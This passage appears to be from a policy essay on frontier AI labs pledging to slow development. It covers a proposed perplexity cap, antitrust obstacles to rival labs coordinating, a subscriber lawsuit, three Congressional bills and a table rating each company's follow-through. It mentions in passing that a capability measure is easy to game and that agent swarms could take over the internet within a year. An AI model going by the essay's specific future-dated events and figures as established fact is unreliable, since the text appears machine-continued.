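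OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal until others accept it. But it is a real invitation and, unlike most of the September statements, it includes something to measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and can become much better at a task without predicting text any better.

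That exchange is probably the best sign in the record that the companies can move from slogans to specific terms. One company named a measure, and another disclosed its results and explained what was wrong with the measure. Whether the companies go on to agree on terms depends partly on the law.

### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and they cannot easily justify such agreements on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

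On 18 September 2026, six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down and so reducing what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public statements of 12 September and the employees' statement of July. They will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement rather than just a shared opinion.

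The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. So even if the plaintiffs win, companies can still do nearly everything that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far. But the suit threatens OpenAI's proposal for shared limits and the second step of Amodei's plan.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Anthropic can therefore say that it sought an agreement, even though it doesn't have one. Altman's reply will make it harder for OpenAI to blame antitrust law later.

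An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws, because they might use the chance to stifle competition. His fear is reasonable, since three laboratories allowed to agree on twelve weeks of testing could also agree on a price. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. Any company that says the law prevents it from coordinating should be able to show that it has asked the department.

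### Three bills

A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't need to make agreements with their rivals. As of 4 December, Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

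| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

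The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the companies said they wanted in September. It would give evaluators the government backing that Karpf thinks they need, and it is the only one of the three bills that includes a power to limit the speed of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei has said that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months. And Trump, who could veto any of the bills, has rejected calls for new AI rules.

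These bills make the fourth question much easier to ask. A company that wants pacing can say which bills it supports, which clauses it would change and what it has told legislators in private. Altman has asked for "a federal framework", which doesn't answer the question.

### Rating four companies

The table applies the five questions to the companies whose leaders backed a slower pace on 12 September. The entries are judgements based on the public record in early December, and some could change quickly.

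| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bore a cost? | Yes, of uncertain size | Yes, of uncertain size | Unclear |
| Specific and open to inspection? | Partly: evaluators and a 14-day wait | Partly: 30-minute alerts | Little beyond the accord |
| Invited rivals to match it? | Yes, but without firm terms | Yes, with a disputed measure | Welcomed Amodei's invitation |
| Backed binding rules? | Mixed: strong requests, weaker draft | Mixed | Unclear |
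| Conduct fits its words? | Mixed: much faster than a year ago | Mixed: reports of ignored warnings | Unclear |

OpenAI's rating on binding rules is "mixed" because Altman welcomed consistent federal requirements, but Brockman helped fund a political group that opposed strict state requirements. The money was Brockman's, not the company's, so people may disagree about how much it should count.

Google and SpaceXAI, both rated "unclear", may have delayed models without announcing it, but a delay that no rival knows about can't persuade a rival to wait. They could change their ratings fairly easily by publishing how pacing has affected their training schedules. Anthropic faces a test in January, when it must either start training its next model or extend the delay. The evaluators inside the company should be able to say whether its security and alignment have improved enough to justify the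 choice.
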